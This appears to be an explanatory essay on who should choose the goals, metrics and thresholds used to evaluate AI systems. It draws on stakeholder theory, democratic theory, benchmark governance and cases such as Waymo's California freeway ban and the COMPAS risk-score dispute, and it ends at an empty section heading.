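# Who Should Set the Success Criteria for AI Systems: Identifying Stakeholders in Evaluation

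## What a stakeholder is and how a success criterion is made

AI evaluation means measuring how an AI system behaves and how it affects the people around it, in order to decide whether to release it, buy it, keep it or switch it off. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025), which surveys more than 125 papers, defines the field in roughly these terms. If a program that reads X-rays misses one tumour in twenty, someone still has to decide whether that is good enough, and the program's maker, the radiologists and the patients may disagree. All of them are stakeholders, meaning people or groups with an interest in how an AI system performs because they build, buy, use or oversee it, or because it affects them.

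In a hypothetical case, a company receives 1,000 applications for warehouse-supervisor jobs and buys software that scores each one. Recruiters read the applications that score above a cut-off, and everyone else gets an automatic rejection. The firm that built the software is the developer. The company is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system on its own customers, patients, staff or citizens (here, job applicants). The applicants are decision subjects, the people a system helps to make decisions about. They belong to the wider class of affected non-users, which includes anyone the system affects who does not operate it, such as an applicant's family.

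### Goal, metric and threshold

A success criterion is a statement of what a system must achieve to count as good enough. A complete one has a goal, a metric and a threshold. Evaluators measure the metric to judge whether the system meets the goal, and the threshold is the value that separates a pass from a fail. For the screening software, the goal might be for recruiters to spend their time on suitable people, the metric could be the share of forwarded applicants who are suitable, and the threshold could be 75%.

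That goal is the company's, but an applicant would more likely want the software not to reject people who could do the job, and a regulator would want to know whether it breaks discrimination law. Such differences can be hard to notice when groups use the same terms. Burden and colleagues observe that developers and regulators test a system to learn whether it is safe to deploy, while adopters want to know whether it can take over a task, and that both groups call their testing "capability evaluation".

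The arithmetic starts with the metric. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants are suitable and the company can set the cut-off high or low.

| | Strict cut-off | Loose cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Applications forwarded to recruiters | 120 | 300 |
| Suitable applicants among them | 96 | 160 |
| Suitable applicants rejected | 104 | 40 |
| Precision (suitable share of those forwarded) | 80% | 53% |
| Recall (forwarded share of those suitable) | 48% | 80% |
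| Reading time at five minutes each | 10 hours | 25 hours |

If the criterion is 75% precision, the software passes at the strict cut-off and fails at the loose one. If it is 75% recall, the results are reversed. Precision suits the company and its recruiters because it limits the time spent reading unsuitable applications, while recall suits the applicants. The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of metric. If the required recall is lowered from 75% to 45%, the software passes on both precision and recall at the strict cut-off, although it rejects 64 more suitable people there than at the loose one.

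A company normally learns whether someone was suitable from a manager's rating some months after hiring, and people whom the software rejected never get a rating. The company can therefore estimate precision, the metric that suits it, from its own files. Estimating recall would cost more, because the company would have to interview or hire a sample of the people it turned down.

Averages bring a further choice. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, give the example of a test set with 90 people from one group and 10 from another. A system that is right about all of the first and wrong about all of the second scores 90% accuracy. The ten could be applicants who took years off to raise children, and nobody will see the failure unless someone decides to report that group separately. (Which measure of fairness to apply between groups is a dispute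 of its own, because the measures can conflict.)

Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 12*, Australian government agencies must select several complementary metrics, compare the consequences of false alarms and misses, and document the trade-offs so that stakeholders understand them. The agency still chooses the trade-offs, which makes it the criteria-setter, the person or body with the final say over goals, metrics and thresholds. A criteria-setter may hold a consultation, which means asking other parties for their views but keeping the decision. Decision authority is the power to settle a criterion or to stop the project.

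### "Affected" and "having a claim"

*Working with Stakeholders*, a text for people who evaluate public programmes, traces the word "stakeholder" to the Stanford Research Institute, which used it in 1963 for people who owned no stock in a company but whose support the company needed to survive. In 1984 the management scholar R. Edward Freeman widened the term to include any group or individual that "can affect or is affected by" the achievement of an organisation's objectives.

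Engineers mostly use a differently worded definition. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, *Systems and software engineering* (2023), defines a stakeholder as an individual or organisation with a "right, share, claim, or interest" in a system, or in its having the characteristics they need.

Freeman's test is causal and covers both those who can affect an organization's objectives and those who are affected by them. A consultant who sells CVs tuned to beat the screening software can affect the company's hiring and is therefore a stakeholder, though hardly anyone would say the consultant has a claim on how the software performs. A rival employer who hires good applicants the software rejected also qualifies. People whose old applications the developer used as training data may have a claim based on legal rights over those data, even though the software will never score them and they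 are unaffected by whether the company fills its jobs.

The two lists overlap more than their wordings suggest, because "interest" can be read broadly. SEBoK's *Stakeholder (glossary)*, an entry in an online handbook of systems engineering, preserves a 2010 version of the ISO definition. That version's examples include users, developers, suppliers and regulators, but nobody who is only affected by the system. The 2023 edition adds people whom a system influences "positively or negatively", and notes that stakeholders' interests can oppose each other or the system. The separate ISO vocabulary for AI, which the software vendor Holistic AI quotes, is closer to Freeman's definition because it covers even people who only perceive that a decision affects them.

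The definitions still differ in two ways. Under a claim-based wording, someone, usually the organisation running the project, has to accept that an effect amounts to a claim. Freeman's definition takes the organisation's objectives as fixed, which is awkward when the dispute is about what the objective should be.

### Standing, measurement, weighting

Getting from a list of stakeholders to a criterion requires further decisions. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) separates three decisions involved in deriving one rule from many people's views: standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what each person values) and aggregation (how to combine those values into a single result). Baum discusses AI that acts on society's moral views, but notes that the same decisions arise in every social choice. Choosing success criteria is one such choice. A party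 has standing if the criteria must reflect its interests. Aggregation, or weighting, is how much each party's interests or votes count when someone combines them. Measurement in Baum's sense is of people's values and is separate from the metric, which measures the system.

Baum illustrates standing with self-driving cars. Driving fast benefits a car's occupants, while driving slowly saves energy, which benefits nearly everybody else. Baum cites a study that found a 13% spread in energy efficiency depending on how the car's software drives. If the car learns its driving style from its occupants, only they have standing. Similarly, if screening software learns from recruiters' past choices, only the recruiters have standing.

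Measurement could mean a survey of applicants, a count of complaints or a few long interviews, and the results will differ. Weighting can reverse an outcome even when nobody's view changes. Suppose the developer, the company's managers and all eight recruiters prefer the strict cut-off and the 1,000 applicants prefer the loose one. The loose cut-off wins if each person gets one vote, but loses by three to one if each category does.

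Baum thinks the parties can't make these three decisions among themselves, at least not at the start. A committee can vote on whether to admit new members, but someone had to pick the first members and the voting rule. Women in the United States first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. For the same reason, Baum thinks designers can't leave the AI to work out whose values matter. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a later paper by Baum presented by Baum's employer, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, addresses how all three decisions can be manipulated. In the hiring case, a developer could get a favorable result by surveying only the applicants who got jobs.

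### Procedures for finding the stakeholders

The simplest way to identify stakeholders is to follow the system from specification to use and list everyone involved or affected. Active parties specify, build, deploy or operate the system. Passive parties do none of these things, but the system may affect them substantially. For the screening software, the active parties include the developer's engineers, the company's managers and the recruiters, while the passive parties include the applicants, groups that are scarce in the training data, and perhaps the towns around the warehouses. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026) start from this distinction in *ECHO*, a method for anticipating harm from AI, which they try on hiring. They gave the language model GPT-4 a sample list from a loan scenario, got back more roles than they could use, and kept four after a pilot: applicant, marginalised applicant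 groups, developer and company. The recruiter, who would use the software every day, is not a separate entry. To learn which harms each party might suffer, they asked 251 students and ChatGPT-4 to judge short scenarios. In Baum's terms, the applicants had standing, but the judgments came from other people and a model imagining the applicant's position.

Mitchell, Agle and Wood published a model in 1997 that ranks the parties as well. A manager checks each party for power over the organisation, the legitimacy of its claim, and urgency, meaning that the claim is pressing and matters a great deal to whoever makes it. The more of these attributes a party has, the sooner the manager should respond, and a party with none is not a stakeholder. The head of personnel has all three. A regulator has power and legitimacy, and gains urgency when it opens an inquiry. Applicants have a legitimate claim,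 which is urgent if they are out of work, but they have very little power until they find a lawyer or a journalist. An applicant who does not know that software made the decision presses no claim, so has only legitimacy. The model seems to predict fairly well whom managers will listen to, but it is a poor guide to whom they should listen to, because it ranks people partly by their power.

Werner Ulrich, a social scientist in Switzerland, built the gap between "is" and "ought" into a method called critical systems heuristics in the 1980s. Ulrich (2022), in *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*, sets out twelve questions about a project's sources of motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy. One answers each of them twice, for how things are and for how they should be. Several bear directly on success criteria:

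- Who is the client, the party whose interests the project serves? At present the company. Arguably it ought to be suitable applicants too.
- What is the measure of success? Recruiters' hours saved. It ought perhaps to include suitable people rejected.
- Who can change that measure? The head of personnel, within what the developer's dashboard can display. One might want the staff council to have a vote.
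- Who is the witness for those affected but not involved? Nobody. An equality body or a job-seekers' association could be.

The mismatches between the two answers are the useful result. Evaluators of public programmes also use the method, and BetterEvaluation's *Critical system heuristics* explains what the method adds by distinguishing "purposive" evaluation, which takes the goal as given and examines the means, from "purposeful" evaluation, which examines both. Ulrich insists that the questions cannot determine the right boundary. They reveal what each side has assumed, and the choice of boundary is then a matter of legitimacy, which democratic institutions should decide. A reader who had used the questions in a master's project commented under Ulrich's article that interviewees liked the idea but found the wording inaccessible. Ulrich replied that most people manage with the short versions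 once they understand the intent.

Evaluators of schools and social programmes had to decide whose questions to answer long before evaluators of AI did. In the United States, the National Institute of Education, a federal research agency, came to advocate a "stakeholder approach", which Carol Weiss attributes to decades of criticism of how evaluators worked. Egon Guba's 1969 paper, for example, was titled "The Failure of Educational Evaluation". Under the stakeholder approach, evaluators asked the parties what they wanted to know before designing the study. Guba and Yvonna Lincoln later expanded on this. Their evaluator looks for the people who run a programme, those who benefit from it and those it harms, and collects from each group its claims in the programme's favour, its concerns, and the issues on which reasonable people differ. Each interviewee also names someone likely to see the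 programme differently, so the list grows. The groups then negotiate whatever they cannot agree on.

At the company, managers would claim that the software saves time. Recruiters might worry that they cannot explain a rejection, and an applicant might worry that a career break had counted against her. Whether a career break should count at all would be an issue to negotiate. This is the only one of the procedures in which the same interviews produce both the criteria and the list of stakeholders, but it is slow. *Stakeholder participation in evaluation design* (1987) covers two evaluations with small local service agencies and gives a qualified "yes" to the question of whether the participation was worth the effort.

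The procedures agree about managers and developers. They part over people at the edges:

| Party | Active and passive list | Power, legitimacy, urgency | Ulrich's questions | Guba and Lincoln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who complain | Passive | High priority, higher if they sue | Affected, can speak for themselves | Interviewed |
| Applicants unaware that software rejected them | Passive | Low priority | Affected, need a witness | Missed unless someone names them |
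| People whom the software deterred from applying | Easily missed | Low priority | Affected, need a witness | Missed unless someone names them |
| Consultant who tunes CVs | Missed | Power without legitimacy | Outside the company's control | Perhaps named by a recruiter |

The people in the two middle rows matter most for the criteria. Suitable applicants who never learn that software rejected them are harmed by errors that would lower recall but not precision, and people who never applied are counted in neither figure. A company that ranked its stakeholders only by power, legitimacy and urgency would probably choose the strict cut-off and hear few objections. Ulrich's question about the witness is the most likely to bring the missing people into the discussion, but someone taking part must be willing to answer it honestly.

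### Recording who chose

Readers cannot judge a choice of criteria if nobody wrote down who made it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common record for AI test results, based on a review of 52 papers and interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. The record is already in use as a public tool covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule). The reporting framework behind the cards covers an evaluation from design to publication, and the evaluation's goals come first under design. Another field shows whether a result comes from the developer, a third-party evaluator (an organisation other than the developer or deployer that tests or audits a system) or a collaboration.

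For the median benchmark, documentation covered only 10.7% of the fields they checked. In 98.2% of pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a result. This matters because when several organisations reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% tolerance in about half the cases. Who reports the result also matters. Barocas and colleagues point out that outsiders tend to have more credibility but often see only a system's inputs and outputs, whereas developers know the system well but have more reason to evaluate it leniently.

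The people who run a test may not be the ones who chose what it tests for. A developer may run a benchmark that a university wrote, and an outside tester may apply a threshold that its client set. To show who set the criterion for the screening software, a card would have to state that the head of personnel set the goal, that precision was the default metric on the developer's dashboard, that the purchasing department wrote 75% into the contract after consulting the recruiters, and that nobody consulted the applicants.

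## Arguments about who should decide

A record can show that a purchasing department wrote 75% precision into a contract without asking the applicants, but not whether the department was entitled to make that choice. Most arguments about entitlement appeal to one of five grounds: a party is affected, knows best, will answer for the outcome, pays for or owns the system, or has a mandate from voters. Several of these arguments are much older than AI and come from disputes about who should govern.

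### Informing, setting and vetoing

The grounds are easier to compare once it is clear what a party is asking for. An applicant might want to supply information, such as why good supervisors often have gaps in their CVs. She might want to help set the criterion by voting on whether the metric is precision or recall. Or she might want a veto, which would let her stop the company from using the software at all. A party can hold any of these powers without the others. For example, a regulator may be able to ban the software but have no say over the cut-off, and the engineer who picks the cut-off usually can't cancel the launch.

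*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a scale for how much power an organisation has handed to a democratic process such as an election or a citizens' assembly. At level 0 the organisation decides alone. At level 1 the process only informs the organisation, which picks the question and interprets the answer. At level 2 the process produces a finished rule, which takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand. At level 3 the organisation can no longer veto the rule. At level 4 it commits in advance to start a binding process whenever a stated condition occurs, and at level 5 it also gives up control over when and how such processes run. One company can sit at different levels for different decisions. The scale does not address why people should have this power.

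| Ground | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Being affected | The system changes people's lives. People are entitled to some control over decisions that do so. | Everyone the system affects should have a say in its criteria. |
| Expertise | Some criteria are better than others, and a few people can tell which. Whoever decides best should decide. | Experts should set the criteria. |
| Answering for the outcome | Some party will face a lawsuit or lose a licence if the system does harm. Blaming people for what they could not control is unfair. | That party should set the criteria, or at least be free to refuse the system. |
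| Paying or owning | Owners may decide what their property is for. Buyers may decide what they will pay for. | Owners and buyers should settle the criteria by contract. |
| Public mandate | The criteria bind people who never agreed to them. Only a body those people can elect and remove may bind them. | Elected bodies, or agencies under them, should set the criteria. |

### Being affected

Roman law had the maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) trace its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl and identify Robert Goodin's version as the most expansive. Under Goodin's all-affected interests principle, everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that could possibly affect them.

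The reason for this extravagant-sounding view is that a company can't tell whom to ask about a decision until it has made it. Suppose the company with the screening software is considering whether to use it for drivers' jobs as well. The drivers have a claim to be heard if it does, but seem to be unaffected, and so to have no claim, if it doesn't. Angell and Huseby (2020) distinguish people who are actually, probably and possibly affected. Nobody can identify the people actually affected in advance, and identifying those probably affected requires a forecast, which gives power to the forecaster. Including everyone possibly affected avoids both problems but lets in nearly everyone. Dahl saw the difficulty, and quoted a Latin American friend's half-serious suggestion that his people should take part in United States elections.

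The political theorist Mark Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, replies that this result is absurd only if every effect entitles a person to an equal vote. Warren counts effects on two essential interests, people's ability to develop their capacities and their ability to govern their own lives. The larger the effect, the stronger the person's claim. That claim need not be met by a vote, and can instead be met by legal standing, public argument or an advocacy group that speaks for the people concerned. On this view, an applicant who may lose a livelihood has a strong claim, a recruiter facing tedious reading has a weaker one, and a rival employer who hires rejected candidates has almost none.

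Warren's reply works better against the "nearly everyone" objection than against the problem of timing, because someone still has to judge beforehand whose essential interests are at stake. It also doesn't show that affected people should set the threshold. It most clearly supports their right to be heard before the decision and to contest it afterwards.

### Expertise

The argument from expertise in the table depends on the premise that whoever decides best should decide. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) calls the step from knowing better to having authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund points out that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, so patients' deference to doctors is not a counterexample. Applicants have not given comparable consent to the engineer's choice of metric.

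Estlund requires a claim to expertise to be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, including mistaken ones. It need not be acceptable to everyone, because then a single fanatic could block any authority. In an exchange on the website Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund explains that such claims tend to fail because educated people may share other traits that narrow their moral outlook, and even if they don't, it is reasonable to worry that they might. Machine-learning engineers may know which metric is statistically stable, but whether rejecting a suitable applicant is worse than wasting an hour of a recruiter's time is partly a moral question, and engineers might lean one way for reasons unrelated to their training.

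In *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the economist Bryan Caplan reports the philosopher Jason Brennan's reply that defenders of rule by the well-informed need not claim that knowledge gives anyone a right to power. They can claim instead that ignorance or irrationality disqualifies people from exercising power over others. This avoids the fallacy of inferring authority from knowledge, but someone still has to decide who is too ignorant, and that judgment must be acceptable to those it excludes. Ignorance about success criteria is also often easy to fix, since a metric such as recall takes about ten minutes to explain.

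Experts can be wrong about the facts as well. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a model that seemed to predict strokes from a patient's earlier injuries and colonoscopies. The data recorded diagnoses rather than strokes themselves, so the model had mostly learned who uses health care a lot. The paper also describes a waiting-time target for emergency departments in English hospitals. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients said so in a survey. Patients had information that the people running the metric lacked. People without AI training may also have different criteria in mind. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), a study in which such people create their own fairness criteria, cites earlier findings that they often mean something different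 by fairness than experts do.

### Answering for the outcome

A radiologist can lose her licence over a report she signs, so it seems unfair to make her rely on software when she had no say in its rate of missed tumours. This is a good reason to let her refuse the software, but a weaker reason to let her or her hospital set the criterion, because people who fear blame tend to protect themselves. A hospital worried about lawsuits over missed tumours could demand a threshold at which the software flags nearly every scan, which would reduce the hospital's legal risk but lead to unnecessary biopsies for patients.

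Liability also depends on law and contracts, which powerful parties help to write. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) observe that large technology firms have stressed that they are not liable for what individuals do with their products, and that a firm without liability has less incentive to work with the communities it may harm. Such firms still choose their own metrics. If a party's say depended on answering for the outcome, a developer that disclaimed responsibility should lose its say.

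One reply is to reverse the argument and make whoever sets the criterion liable for it. This would remove the mismatch and give the criteria-setter a reason to find out about harms early. Liability can discipline a criteria-setter, but some other method is still needed to choose one.

### Paying and owning

Most companies follow this argument by default. Suresh and colleagues describe firms as set up primarily to protect shareholders' interests, and a manager who let applicants set the cut-off would have to justify the extra fifteen hours of reading. The argument also has some merit. Owners lose money when a product fails, and dissatisfied buyers can go elsewhere, so both have reason to choose criteria carefully.

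But a contract settles matters only between those who sign it. The developer and the company can agree on 75% precision, while the harm falls on suitable applicants who are not party to the agreement and mostly don't know it exists. Applying does not amount to consent if they don't know about the agreement. In discussing consent to government, Estlund argues that people cannot consent to something without realising it, since the point of requiring consent is to let them decide.

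Defenders of ownership can answer that the law should deal with harm to outsiders. The legislature forbids discrimination or makes firms pay for harm, and the owner chooses freely within those limits. This division is reasonable where the law covers these harms. Fung and Gray doubt that it always does, noting that governments are often unwilling or unable to curb large corporations. Even so, few dispute that ownership entitles an owner at least to withdraw its own system whenever it likes.

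### Public mandate

If the law has to set the limits, elected bodies also have a claim to decide. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that societies should assign rule-setting to the institutions whose authority they already accept, because people reject even systems that work when they cannot see who made the rules or how to have a decision reviewed. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, add that consultations run by private firms cannot replace democratic politics, and that some matters, such as the coercive enforcement of law, need stronger approval than a workshop can give.

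Elected bodies are slow, though, and AI products change every few months. Legislatures are also open to capture, where an industry gains influence over its regulators. A legislature can reduce the delay by setting the goal and leaving the metric and threshold to an agency. Capture is harder to prevent, and delegation may make it worse, because fewer people watch an agency than a parliament. Publishing the reasons for decisions and giving people a real right to challenge them both help. The risk of capture should also be compared with the alternative of letting a company set its own criteria, which its owners would control from the start.

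Estlund explains why a public body can have authority even when it makes mistakes. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even if it is wrong, because a trial is a procedure that tends to get things right and that people with many different views can accept. The same reasoning gives a law on AI testing some authority over an engineer who knows of a better test. The reasoning does not apply to a procedure so captured that it no longer tends to get things right.

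### Participation as decoration

Organisations can respond to these arguments by inviting people to take part and then doing what they had already planned. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls this "participation-washing". The paper distinguishes participation as work (people label images or correct errors, often unpaid and unaware that they are doing so), as consultation (short projects that ask for views) and as justice (long partnerships in which people share control). Its example of consultation going wrong comes from city planning. When cities began to require workshops before issuing permits, experts could hold them for show, ignore what people recommended and still get the permit.

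Such exercises waste time and, more seriously, let the project claim public support. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) also criticizes them for taking the system's existence for granted and inviting comments only on how to improve it.

In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, a well-known case, about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. Suresh and colleagues note that the company kept the principles with high agreement and dropped the controversial ones, such as whether to put individual or collective good first. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used the result to train a research model and used one clause in a deployed model. The public's input therefore had some effect, and the company published what it did. But Anthropic treated that input as information and decided for itself which disagreements counted.

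One of two sorts of reply is to do participation properly. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026) asks developers to involve affected people before choosing the architecture and metrics, and to let them help decide whether the system should exist. Sloane and colleagues want people whose participation is work to be paid or able to opt out, consultation to be designed for each setting, and projects that claim to pursue justice to make long-term commitments. Ovadya and colleagues want the organisation to promise in advance what it will do with the result. This seems the most useful remedy, because outsiders can check it. A citizens' council that wants a system stopped, as Amsterdam's did, would then know from the start whether the organisation has to heed it.

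The other reply is to ask for less participation. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich objects that broad public involvement in AI decisions duplicates existing institutions and uses up resources in ways that themselves lead to injustice. Someone looking for work, for example, has more pressing things to do than attend design meetings. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) answer eight sceptical arguments of this kind, while granting that democratization may have real drawbacks. The duplication objection is a good one where existing institutions set limits on a system, but it doesn't apply to a benefits algorithm or a chatbot that no agency has looked at.

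### Hundreds of millions of users

A warehouse company could interview its applicants, but a chatbot company would find it harder to consult 500 million users, who live under different laws and use the chatbot for everything from homework to medical questions. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, ask whether everyone becomes a stakeholder once a system faces the whole public. If each user had an equal vote, a single vote would have almost no effect on the result.

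Suresh and colleagues think there is a "participatory ceiling" on how far communities can shape a general-purpose model, because people know most about their own circumstances and such a model needs rules that apply regardless of circumstances. A high-school teacher can say a good deal about the risks of an AI tutor in her classroom, but she is little better placed than anyone else to say whether a model should put respect above clear intentions.

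Sortition, or drawing participants by lot, is the standard method when there are too many users to consult them all. A random sample of 1,000 measures the share of users who hold a view to within about three percentage points, whether there are one million users or 500 million. It represents small groups less reliably. If 0.1% of 500 million users have a rare disability, a panel of 1,000 would include one of them on average, and would have a 37% chance of including none. Organisers can reserve seats for small groups, but then someone has to choose the groups. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which models an AI system as a rule for combining people's preferences, leaves open who the stakeholders are and how to assess their relative importance.

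Another answer is to stop trying to settle everything at the level of the model. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, reviewed OpenAI's 2023 scheme, which paid ten teams to design procedures for public input. They found that the programme assumed participation must scale, concern a single model and end in consensus. Suresh and colleagues instead propose dividing participation into layers. In their hypothetical medical case, patient organisations pool recordings of different accents and decide what audits a transcription tool must pass. Each clinic then decides with its own patients whether to use the tool. The participants know the setting, and at the clinic they have something close to a veto over the tool. The layers help less with faults in the underlying model, which every tool built on it inherits.

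*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting reports from the public after release and looking for patterns in them. This suits large systems, because more users mean more reports. It also eases the timing problem with the all-affected principle, since people can report after the system has affected them. However, it doesn't help people who don't know that a system was involved.

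### Who writes the benchmarks

Criteria in AI research often spread without an identifiable setter whom others could petition, though much of the discussion above assumes there is one. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that benchmarks concentrate power in the institutions that write the popular ones. Developers adjust their systems to score higher on these benchmarks because a high score brings citations, customers and trust. Buyers, journalists and regulators then read the score as evidence of quality or safety. The institution that wrote the benchmark has then in effect set a goal for the field without being asked to.

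Branford and Kraft cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which over-represented men and Western places. They also cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of what they measured or gave no definition. They describe many researchers as participating without authority, meaning that these researchers can compete but don't set the terms. Although anyone may publish a benchmark, Branford and Kraft argue that getting one adopted is difficult because it depends on visibility and on fitting what the field already cares about.

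Money can matter too. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics that the research organisation Epoch AI created, and then advertised its o3 model's score on it in December 2024. According to Branford and Kraft, the two organisations had agreed to keep the funding quiet until the release, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. This doesn't prove the score was inflated, but OpenAI had funded a test used to evaluate its own model, and outsiders could not take that into account.

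The argument is persuasive about influence but less so about authority, because a benchmark isn't binding until others decide to rely on it, and they can stop. Branford and Kraft also leave aside domination, the philosopher Iris Marion Young's term for exclusion from decision-making, although it is the part of her theory closest to the question of who decides. Still, benchmark authors hold their position through expertise and funding, so Estlund's question applies to them as well. Branford and Kraft want regulators to provide forums where people can contest evaluations, and they want those evaluations tied to particular uses.

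### A hard case: driverless taxis

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless taxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, from the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. Yet Fortune reported that month that, in Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo appears to pass easily if the metric is injuries per mile but fails if it is entries into active work zones, which raises the question of who should choose the metric.

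| Ground | Party it favours | Criterion that party might choose |
|---|---|---|
| Being affected | Road crews, emergency crews, other drivers, taxi drivers | No entries into work zones or emergency scenes |
| Expertise | Waymo's engineers and independent safety researchers | Injuries per mile, with separate figures for rare situations |
| Answering for the outcome | Waymo, since there is no driver to blame | Whatever keeps serious claims rare |
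| Paying or owning | Alphabet's shareholders and paying passengers | Safe enough to keep growing |
| Public mandate | The state, or the cities | Depends on which of them decides |

The affected parties don't agree. Road crews have their lives at stake, which on Warren's account gives them a strong claim, and they can learn little about their own danger from an average over 270 million miles. But if the 82% figure holds on freeways, a ban also means that human drivers will hurt some people who would otherwise have been safe. Those people have just as much at stake, and nobody can name them in advance. *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026) notes that driverless taxis have impeded first responders, so people waiting for an ambulance are affected too. *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (KPBS, 2026)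 reports that transport workers and labour leaders joined two council members to speak about the expansion. Their livelihoods also matter, but a work-zone metric would not measure them.

The argument from mandate supports two elected levels of government, the state and the city. The state's department held a veto and used it, while San Diego's council could only make requests. *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (Voice of San Diego, 2026) reports that the council unanimously passed a resolution urging the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate. Local transport officials repeated the demand after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station, according to *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026). Waymo could also stop rides itself, and it suspended freeway rides across the country although the order covered only California.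 *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had allowed freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas.

Separating the powers settles some of this. Waymo's engineers have the data and should have to supply it. Road and emergency crews should be heard before anyone fixes a threshold for work zones, because they know how those zones are run. Shareholders should not be able to overrule a safety ban, because the people at risk never agreed to that risk. That leaves the state and the cities. Their mandates don't settle which of them should decide, but looking at who is affected can help. Freeways cross city limits, so the state has the better claim to set criteria for them. A blocked trolley station mostly harms the people of one city, so that city has the better claim there.

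One drawback of giving cities control over their own streets, however, is that they can set a criterion strict enough to amount to a ban. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) reports that the council was due to vote on October 1, 2026 on requiring a human monitor in every driverless taxi, a measure that the mayor had criticised and could block. The requirement would remove much of the reason for making taxis driverless, because companies would still have to pay someone to sit in each car.

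## Risk scores and credit ratings, where each party wants a different metric

The two sides in the dispute over COMPAS counted the same events and still reached opposite verdicts, whereas a driverless taxi can pass on injuries per mile and fail on work zones because those metrics count different events. COMPAS is a score that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, and the American company Northpointe sold it to criminal-justice agencies. Defendants booked into jail answer a questionnaire, and the software turns their answers into a number from 1 to 10. Northpointe called 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County in Florida used the number mainly to decide whom to hold in jail before trial.

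### The 2016 dispute

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the American investigative newsroom tested the score in 2016. Reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request and matched them with court records. They had at least two years of later history for 7,214 people scored before trial. They counted any score above 4 as high because, according to Northpointe's user guide, supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones. The text below uses the same cutoff.

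| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People followed | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| High score among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low score among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended among those with a high score | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

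ProPublica judged the score by its errors. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than black defendants to have a low score. Northpointe answered that a high score meant much the same thing for both groups, since 63% of black defendants with a high score reoffended, compared with 59% of white defendants with one.

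The company's earlier validation study had used a different metric, concordance, which is the chance that a person who reoffends has a higher score than one who does not. It found 67% for black defendants and 69% for white ones, while ProPublica got between 62% and 63% for both. The company's study also gave 70% as the usual threshold for satisfactory accuracy, slightly above its own overall figure of 68%.

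Defendants can be compared by sex as well as by race. Of the women with scores of 8 to 10, 47.5% reoffended, compared with 61.2% of the men. By the vendor's preferred test, the score was biased against women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. Choosing which groups to compare is part of setting the criterion, as it was when Amsterdam tested its welfare check for bias.

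Northpointe had set the criteria in its own validation work, which was common. A 2013 review of 19 such tools found that most had been validated in only one or two American studies, often by the people who developed them. ProPublica, which had no official role, then applied its own criteria. Neither organization let defendants help choose the metric.

The data have problems too. They count only new offences that led to a jail booking as "reoffending", because nobody has a record of the crimes that police miss. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, that group's recorded reoffending rate will be too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, also reported an important mistake in the two-year data files, which many later studies had reused.

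### Why the score could not pass both tests

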